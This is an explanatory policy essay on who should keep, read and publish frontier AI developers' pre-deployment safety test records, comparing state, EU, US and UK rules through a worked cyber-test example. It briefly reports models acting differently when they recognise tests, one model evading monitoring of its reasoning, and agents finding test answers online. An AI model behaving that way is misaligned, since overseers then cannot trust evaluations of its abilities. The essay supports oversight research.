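# Who should hold the safety test records of advanced AI systems: access, confidentiality and competitive risk

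## What a safety test record contains, and the difference between holding, seeing and publishing it

Before companies release an advanced AI model, they test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. Both are called pre-deployment tests. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier developers, use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Each test also produces a record, and people in AI policy disagree about who should keep it, who should read it and how much of it the public should see.

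*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the research group METR, compares pre-deployment tests of AI models to crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials of medical devices. But it notes that an unsold car endangers almost nobody, whereas a developer's staff may misuse a powerful model, or thieves may steal it, months before launch. METR therefore considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary but insufficient, so even a perfect test record covers only part of the risk.

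### The file behind a 30% success rate

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. It sets 40 tasks and lets the model try each one 10 times, for a total of 400 attempts. The model succeeds in 120 of them, and the developer publishes a success rate of 30%.

The file behind that figure starts with a plan. The team writes down what it wants to measure and what result would change the company's behaviour. In this case, the company would have to add safeguards before release if the rate was 40% or more. Setting the threshold in advance stops anyone from choosing it after seeing the score. The file next contains the tasks, which are 40 small simulated networks, each with a planted weakness and a hidden string of text that the model should reach only by breaking in. The team records the exact model version, because the company may keep adjusting the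 model and release a different version from the one it tested. The team also records which programs the model could run, how much text it could generate before the test cut it off, and whether the company's safeguards were on.

Most of the file is 400 transcripts. Each is a step-by-step log of one attempt, with the instructions, the model's written reasoning, every command it issued, every reply from the simulated network and the final answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want the log to cover grading too, including what the grader saw, the rule it applied and its decision. Grading is simple in the invented case because a short program looks for the hidden string. When a task has no single right answer, developers often use a second AI model to grade the attempt, and that model can make mistakes.

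The file also contains discarded runs. Before the final 400 attempts, engineers tried other prompts and settings, fixed bugs and abandoned what did not work. The last two documents are short. They are the summary, which gives the 30% figure, and the release decision, a memo in which managers approve the launch with the existing safeguards because 30% is below 40%.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), real guidance from an international network of testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls for much the same material. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any AI judge, along with the model version, the test code version, the settings, and the configurations they tried and dropped, with reasons. It calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own". The document formally excludes tests of AI agents (models that work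 through many steps with tools, as in the invented case), but adds that many of its practices also apply to them.

Software now writes a good part of the record automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* documents its testing program Inspect, which saves a log of every run, including runs that crash. By default, Inspect saves the log on the machine of whoever ran the test. A log can reach several gigabytes, so Inspect lets a user open only the header, which contains the scores and test details but not the individual attempts. If someone corrects a score with the editing function, the log keeps the old value, the editor's name and the reason. But the same documentation shows how to load a log, change it and write it back. The edit history therefore protects well against honest confusion but less well against someone who wants to hide a result, which is one reason it matters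 who keeps the original.

### Why the summary cannot settle the figure

The transcripts could show that the 30% success rate in the summary is too low or too high, which a reader of the summary alone could not tell. They might show that in 60 of the 280 failures the model refused the task because of its safety training and never tried, and that in another 40 a tool crashed. Neither group measures ability. Without them the rate is 120 out of 300, or 40%, the level at which the plan required more safeguards. If instead the failures are all valid, but in 40 of the 120 successes the model found the hidden string in a file that the test's builders had left in the wrong place, the rate of real break-ins is 80 out of 400, or 20%.

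Faults of this size are fairly common. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples: a scoring bug that led to a 16% underestimate of one Claude model, an overly strict marking rule that took off another 17%, and agents in hacking tests that found the answers on blogs. In some evaluations, errors with tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. They also reworked a test of airline customer service and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered the agents' scores by nearly 50%, on a measure that credits a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of AI agents, reports that one agent's worked examples contained actual test questions. The researchers discovered this only after finishing the evaluations, and could do so because they still had the logs to go through.

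Even with flawless grading, a 30% success rate on 40 network break-in tasks can describe two quite different models. One might solve 12 of the tasks every time and the other 28 never. Another might solve every task three times in ten. An attacker who can try each task ten times gets into 12 networks with the first model and all 40 with the second.

The two patterns also differ in how much can be inferred from the test about tasks outside the set. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of independent observations. If all 400 attempts count as independent, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points. If the model either always or never solves a given task, repeating the task adds no information, so n falls to 40 and the margin grows to about 14 points. Only the wider margin around the 30% score includes the 40% threshold.

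A test record also includes any discarded runs. Perhaps the engineers let the model work ten times longer, saw a score of 45%, and dropped that setting as too expensive. That decision might be reasonable for measuring typical use but not for measuring what a patient attacker could achieve. Outsiders can't judge it unless they know the run took place.

Even the full file has limits. Models sometimes behave differently when something in the task suggests a test, and NAAIMES warns that this can happen even when a model doesn't mention being tested. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better, in some tests, at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Transcripts seem much more useful for detecting a broken grader than for detecting a model that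 conceals what it can do. Reviewing hundreds of them is feasible, however. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, the US government's testing institute, describes how it uses AI tools to search transcripts for cheating and measurement errors.

### What developers publish today

When they release a new model, most frontier developers publish a report, usually called a system card or model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, concludes that the model has abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and that it equals or beats the company's earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. The card also includes unflattering findings. In tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in the live product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the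 models compared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists sections on topics including jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), health advice, false statements and obedience to restrictions.

A card can contain a figure like the invented 30%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, and the model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treats both GPT-6.2 models as having reached its Critical level for cyber ability. To check the 53.5% figure, an outsider would need to know how the successes were distributed across the flaws, how much effort each attempt allowed and what happened in the failed attempts.

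The closest study of what such reports omit, though now rather old, is Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* It examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. It used a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three reports failed the same seven criteria. They all lacked sample questions from the tests, full details of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and a statement of what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion.

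OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test, but did not explain how the test's format might affect the comparison. The report did name the format, which has one correct option per question and is easier than the one the test's makers recommend. When the makers ran their recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Developers may have closed some of these gaps since. But a card could satisfy every item on the STREAM checklist with one example question and answer and descriptions of the rest, while the 400 transcripts stayed with the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes full internal test reports and transcripts as non-public information, which a company may choose to share with outside evaluators.

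### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies have two reasons to withhold material, and the first is commercial. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. In the invented file, a method of combining prompts and tools that gets unusually good work out of the model could qualify, but the 30% figure could not once the company has published it. Confidential business information is a wider class that covers commercial information an agency agrees, or has a legal duty, not to disclose. A planned launch date might belong there without being a trade secret.

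The second reason is that some records could help people do harm. Infobae reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, one of which let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. A transcript of that test might teach a competitor little, but it would give a criminal instructions for exploiting the flaw, at least until it is fixed.

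The two reasons call for different protections. A rival is usually an identifiable company with money to lose, so contracts and lawsuits can partly restrain it, and commercial secrets tend to lose their value over time. Along these lines, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to their public ones, then tell the public after a short delay. Attackers don't sign contracts, and delay helps against them only when someone is about to fix the flaw. It does nothing for details about a pathogen that will be as dangerous in ten years. For such details, the sensible protections are redaction, which means removing passages before anyone else sees the document, and limiting the unredacted version to readers with strong security.

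Some material is sensitive for both commercial and security reasons. The exact settings of a safety filter, for example, could help a competitor copy it and an attacker get past it. A bad test score may be merely embarrassing, but a company has an obvious temptation to label it commercially sensitive or a security risk.

### Keeping, reading, copying and publishing

A demand that developers "share" their test records can mean at least four things. The first is custody, which means keeping the authoritative copy and being responsible for its completeness and safety. The second is access, the right or practical ability to read a record that someone else may keep. The third is permission to copy the record or take it away, and the fourth is permission to publish from it.

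Permission to see the invented file need not include permission to hold or publish it. The developer could keep all 400 transcripts on its own servers and let an examiner read them in a locked room, through an account that expires after a week, while the system logs every file she opens. She would have access but neither custody nor a copy. Her contract might let her publish her conclusion but no quotations. If she did take a copy, the file could leak from a second place, but somebody could also use her copy to detect later changes to the developer's version.

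Access to test records comes in degrees. At the lowest level described in Charnock and colleagues' study of evaluator access, the developer only makes assertions about its internal tests. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which was of some value but did not let METR read those results. At a middle level, the developer describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and at the highest it hands over full reports and transcripts. For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues propose separating reading from publishing. The developer would leave these details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government testing institute, and print that body's statement alongside the results.

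### Regulators and testing institutes

Government bodies that read test records also differ in their legal powers. A regulator can demand information or impose penalties, while a government testing institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on agreements with developers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for instance, invites comments on draft testing practices for voluntary adoption.

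Legal power to demand information does not guarantee deeper access than a voluntary arrangement. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on internal deployments that it does not specify what developers must disclose about those deployments. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave both institutes access to non-public versions of their safety filters, and the government testers found jailbreaks that the companies then used to strengthen the filters. But under a voluntary arrangement, the developer sets the terms. The UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

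There are four main positions on who should hold the records, and a law could combine parts of them. The developer could keep the whole file and answer questions from it. It could submit a copy of the records for a government body to keep. Outside examiners could read the file at the developer's premises or through its systems, without keeping a copy. Or the developer could publish the findings, removing trade secrets and dangerous details only where the case for secrecy is strong.

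## The case for leaving test records with the developer

Leaving test records with the developer is close to current practice in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on advanced AI. Under the accord, each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor and appoints a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise it, so companies have no government office to file their records with. California and New York have passed laws that carry penalties, but these also leave the full records with the company. American car makers similarly certify their own vehicles and keep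 the test records.

### Expertise, working systems and a single copy

The people who built a test are usually the best at reading its results. An engineer who had worked with the tools in the invented break-in test could recognise the 40 crashes at once, while an official seeing the transcripts for the first time might mistake them for failures by the model. National Law Review makes a similar point about safety rules in general, arguing that developers have technical knowledge regulators may lack and that rules prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date.

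A record is also more useful when it is kept with the model it describes. Suppose someone suspects that the 60 refusals in the invented test hide real ability. They could check by repeating those attempts with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. This would take the model, the simulated networks, the tools and a lot of computing power, and the developer has all of them in one place. A state agency with a copy of the logs could read about the refusals but couldn't rerun the attempts. This is a good argument for letting the developer keep a complete working copy, but it doesn't show that the developer should have the only one.

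The argument for keeping a single copy is that each additional holder gives thieves another chance to steal the file. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, independently of the others. With four holders, say the developer, two states and a federal agency, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Real holders would differ a lot in how well they protect the file. But an agency that collected files from every developer would be an attractive target, since one break-in could expose them all. The developer already has to guard the model, which most thieves would want more than the test file. However, a single copy is easier to lose, or to alter without anyone noticing.

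Villasenor (2025) made the economic case in *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 7 May 2025. He teaches law and engineering at UCLA, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published the testimony. He argued that American AI companies are attractive targets for trade-secret theft because they lead the market, and that debates about regulation often overlook the damage it could do to trade secrets. Overly broad reporting rules, he said, "would open the door to economic espionage". His objection leaves room for narrower rules, and he also warned that companies can impede competition by taking trade-secret claims too far. The espionage risk surely depends on what a company has to file. A stolen one-page summary of a risk assessment would reveal much less than 400 stolen transcripts showing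 which prompts and tools get the best work out of a model.

Supporters of developer custody can add that a regulator doesn't need to store records it can demand. Taxpayers, for example, keep their receipts for some years and produce them in an audit, so the tax authority doesn't have to archive papers it would mostly never read. This works because the law specifies what taxpayers must keep and for how long, and because the authority can insist on seeing it, but the state AI laws are weak on both points.

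### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires each of these large developers to publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about that risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.

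By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The act doesn't specify how detailed the summaries must be, so the invented company could probably comply by publishing its 30% figure with a paragraph on the method.

The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. No official has to approve a redaction in advance. Some reformers want to narrow the exception for trade secrets.

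The five-year rule requires a developer to keep only the information it removed from a published document. If the invented company blacked out the names of the 40 tasks in its card, it would have to keep those names. The act doesn't require it to keep the 400 transcripts, because they were never in the card.

A smaller set of documents goes to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risk every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. These filings include pre-deployment test results only if the results form part of an internal-use assessment. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

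The internal-use summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The office must also limit access to the internal-use reports to staff who need them. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this confidentiality among the changes to the bill, which would previously have made the internal-use assessments public.

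### The record-keeping duty that New York dropped

New York came close to requiring much more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature that year. It would have made large developers record the specific tests and results behind their safety assessments, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing procedure. They would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

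In the invented case, the duty would clearly have covered the tasks, the settings, the model version and the scores. It might not have covered all 400 transcripts, because someone can repeat a test without reading the original attempts. It also applied only to tests that the developer used in an assessment, so the company might have argued that it could delete the abandoned run that scored 45%.

The amended law dropped this duty. Language from California's law replaced much of the original text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amending bill, which Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records as adopted on 27 March 2026, repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new article requires developers to keep only what they redact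 from their published documents, and only for five years (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | New York bill passed in 2025 | New York act from 1 January 2027 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping detailed test results | Time in use plus five years | No duty | No duty |
| Keeping unredacted text | Safety protocol, for time in use plus five years | Redacted information, for five years | Redacted information, for five years |
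| Officials' right to see unredacted text | Safety protocol, on request | None stated | None stated |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The 2025 bill came closest to the tax-audit principle. It let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. But the protocol describes the testing procedure, and the access provision did not mention the results.

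A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider extra reporting or publication requirements, which might restore some of what was lost. But a duty to keep records is neither reporting nor publication, so a developer might challenge a rule that created one. In both states the attorney general can sue and could then seek the test file through the court. By then the company may have deleted the file, which would be lawful unless it already had reason to expect a lawsuit.

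### "Trust but verify"

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from a report that Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about what their models can do and what could go wrong, so the government should draw on their expertise and get them to disclose what they know. But the need to make money gives companies a reason to present their findings favourably, so someone independent should be able to check their claims. The report often favours public disclosure, but accepts that some information should go only to carefully chosen readers, such as a government agency or certified auditor.

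Its historical cases mostly show what happens when nobody checks. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they were paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually exposed the evidence and led to a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

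The tobacco case gives some support to developer custody, since the companies kept their records and the courts obtained them, though that took more than 40 years. Independent scientists could also study smokers and the atmosphere without permission from tobacco or oil companies. Nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model without the company's help, so the company's test records matter more than the tobacco companies' files did.

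A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed its approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They see the law as a way to collect evidence while AI is changing quickly, because regulating too early could entrench policies that don't work and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. But they say California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

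One of the report's contributors has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor and a co-lead of the 2025 California report, has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These few moves prove little, but they fit the view that much of the expertise is at the companies, which also makes it harder to staff independent checks.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is harsher. It objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report, by contrast, describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. On test records, at least, the advocacy group's account seems more accurate, because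 the act gives no official an express right to inspect them.

An earlier draft of the act required annual outside audits from 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The signed act requires only that large developers describe how they use third parties. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies.

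### When the developer controls the evidence and the timing

The main weakness of developer custody is that the company under scrutiny decides what evidence exists and when anyone else sees it. It chooses which tests to run, which runs to abandon and which odd results to investigate. This can bias the record even if everyone is honest. In the invented case, a 30% score lets the launch go ahead, so nobody has much reason to search the failures for the refusals and crashes that would raise it to 40%. If the first score had been 45%, the same team would probably have checked the successes very carefully.

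The company also largely controls when it discloses test results. SB 53 allows a developer to publish its summaries on release day, so the state may first see the results when the model is already in use.

A 2026 incident report, though not a test record, illustrates the problem of timing. OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September about a June event involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company had learned of the event in August, so the notice came at least ten weeks after the event and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI knew. A tighter deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because reporting deadlines start only after the company notices something. California's 15 days run from discovery, and New York's 72 hours run from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Both laws also require notice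 only to domestic authorities, and their definitions of a critical safety incident mostly involve deaths, injuries or damage on a huge scale.

Incident reports and test records can overlap. Jefferson Public Radio reported that AI agents attacked business and government websites in 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. The test transcripts may be the best evidence of such an attack, and if the developer keeps the records, the company that has to explain the attack holds the only complete set.

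Supporters can reply that developers should face stricter duties but keep the records. A retention rule like the one New York dropped would make it illegal for a company to delete awkward results. The developer could also calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and give it to a regulator on the day the test ends. That would expose later tampering without creating a second copy of anything sensitive, but it wouldn't reveal that the developer had left an abandoned run out of the file from the start.

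Another reply is that lying is already illegal. Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If managers at the invented company knew that the valid rate was 40% and published 30%, they would probably be breaking the law. If nobody had checked the failures, the company could plead good faith, and the case would depend on whether failing to check was reasonable. Either way, the attorney general would need the transcripts to prove the case. The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the California Legislature. The lower figure is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which a company counts as large.

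Whistleblowers may be the strongest safeguard, because they can reveal that a record exists when outsiders don't know to ask for it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem.

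These protections have gaps. New York's act has no whistleblower section, and California's lawmakers removed contractors from the one in SB 53. An employee who saw the abandoned 45% run could report it under SB 53 if she believed leaving it out made the published summary misleading, but a freelance tester who worked on the same run could not rely on the act's protection.

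## The case for filing test records with the government

Whistleblowers matter so much when the developer holds the test records because nobody outside the company has a copy. If the developer had to send a copy to a public body before releasing the model, while keeping its own working version, officials could find the abandoned 45% run themselves, as long as the filing rules covered discarded runs.

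### What a second copy adds

If a criminal used the invented model to shut down a hospital's network six months after launch, investigators would want to know what the company knew when it released the model. If the company had the only file, somebody could alter it. Even honest staff could muddle it by adding notes that reinterpret old results in light of the attack. A copy filed with the government before release would show what the record contained when it was filed. A digital fingerprint would also reveal that the file had been changed, but it couldn't restore a file that the company had deleted or lost.

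A government copy could also outlast the company. If the developer goes bankrupt or a rival buys it, the testers may leave and the new owner may shut down the servers holding the records. A duty to keep records is hard to enforce against a company that no longer exists. Yet people may still be using the model, especially if it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

Officials with a copy of the records can look for problems they wouldn't have known to ask about. An official who had read only the invented company's system card might demand the 400 transcripts, but she would have no reason to demand a run the card didn't mention. With the whole file, she could search for every run with unusual settings and every attempt in which the model refused.

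A regulator with files from several developers could also compare their models using the same measures. One company might report the share of attempts that succeed, and another the share of tasks that its model solves at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of succeeding at each attempt on every task would score 30% on the first measure and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, on the second. People reading the two companies' system cards might therefore think one model far more dangerous than the other, but a regulator with both sets of transcripts could calculate both measures for both models. The comparison would still be unreliable if the companies had used different tasks, so filing works best alongside some common tests.

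### Registering models, and filing plans before training

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a national database that developers would have to update before they deploy a frontier model. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later co-led the California report, collaborated on the proposal. Each entry would describe the developer, the model's size and functions, its training data and computing power, its security and the monitoring planned after release. It would also give the methods and results of any tests the developer had run. The developer would have to confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

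The proposal to file test records with governments aims to help them see what frontier models can do, identify the models a rule applies to, write new rules for particular abilities, and build their own expertise. McKernon and colleagues argue that such filing is ordinary practice in other risky industries. Under the EU's REACH rules, for example, companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. The US register of organisations that handle certain dangerous substances goes further, because officials confirm the entries by inspection.

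The AI registry would not require developers to get a licence or meet a safety standard. It would be enforced mainly through a rule that other businesses may use only registered models, backed by fines set as a percentage of the developer's turnover. The registry is meant to collect as little information as possible, mostly what developers already have, so the invented company would probably enter its 30% score and a description of the method, but not the 400 transcripts. Officials would learn of the test and could ask about it, but they wouldn't see the 60 refusals in the entry.

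Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers filing before the developer trains the model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to be open about how they assess risk, and to give trusted bodies such as their home governments details too sensitive to publish. Belfield sets out what they could share, including the model's expected training dates, computing power and abilities; the security measures; and the teams that will test it, with their resources and how many weeks they will have.

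Much of the value comes from checking these statements against each other and against later events. Researchers have found that computing power and the amount of training data roughly predict how capable a model will be, so officials have a reason to ask questions if a company's capability forecast doesn't fit its other figures. If the company promised outside testers six weeks and gave them one, a government holding the earlier statement could see the difference.

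Filing a plan in advance would also help expose discarded runs. If the invented company's plan had included the longer run, officials would notice its absence from the results. If the engineers thought of that run only later, the plan wouldn't reveal it, and the rules would have to require a log of every run they started.

Belfield answers two objections. He thinks the burden on companies would be small, because they already have the information and a frontier training run is already a huge undertaking. He takes commercial secrecy more seriously, since training dates and computing power could help rivals guess launch dates and costs. Some details could go only to governments. For example, a company might tell the public only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the government the exact level. Both answers are more convincing for a short statement before training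 than for a full test file, which reveals much more and takes officials far longer to read.

### What the EU receives and what it can demand

The EU comes closest to a working filing system, although companies keep most of the file themselves. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model and write technical documentation that covers the tests and their results. Under Article 53, the developer keeps this documentation and provides it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

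The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds a report that signatories file without being asked. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and gives the results of the relevant tests, how the testers ran and scored them, and how they drew out the model's abilities. The company can redact it only where national security laws require. If the full report isn't ready, the company can send an interim version and may have up to 15 more business days to send the rest, so the details can arrive after the launch.

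The Model Report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the invented file, 100 of the 400 attempts were refusals or crashes. A random five would include at least one of them about 76% of the time. In the alternative version, where the model had found 40 of the hidden strings in the wrong place, the chance of including at least one would be about 41%. Officials can therefore often detect a problem from a small sample, but they can't use it to determine whether the true rate is 20% or 40%.

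Companies that sign the code keep further documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, including detailed descriptions of their tests and the results. California and New York require companies to keep only redacted information, for five years. But a company might keep a detailed description of a test and delete the full set of transcripts.

If the AI Office wants more information than it has received, Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand the documentation and additional information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including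 source code. In the invented case, an official who spotted a crash among the five samples could demand the other 395 transcripts, then test the model if the company no longer had them.

A company that ignores such a demand, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. The Act also has a confidentiality rule for the material officials obtain.

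### In the US, the model goes to government testers

The US also briefly required companies developing the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. President Biden imposed the requirement through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Since then, the federal arrangement has been voluntary. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, from June 2025, CAISI's tasks include making agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first such agreements in August 2024, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after release.

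In the summer of 2026, the White House added a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. According to a column in Semafor, it has confirmed that it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details. A lawsuit has been filed to obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The column says the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. It also cites a Politico report, based on people familiar with the matter, that the framework would apply only to the top American models.

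Official sources therefore confirm the agreements and the framework's existence, while the 30-day period and the scope rest on press reports. In all of these accounts, the developer hands over the model for testing, but none mentions the developer's own test records.

If the government tests the model itself, its testers produce and keep their own record, and they don't have to trust the developer's grading. In the invented case, they might run their own break-in tasks with the safeguards off and get a score well above 30%. But they wouldn't learn about the discarded run that scored 45%, or what the managers knew when they approved the launch. They might also spend much of their 30 days rediscovering which tools crash and which prompts work, information already in the developer's file.

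The US arrangement may change soon. Trump has set up a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, it has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, and its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches.

### What a UK committee wants to change

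British officials also rely on the companies' cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including that officials have no statutory power to access models and that developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. The committee praises the AI Security Institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

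Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion in September. Regulators can't test AI systems before release or block a release that poses unacceptable risks, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

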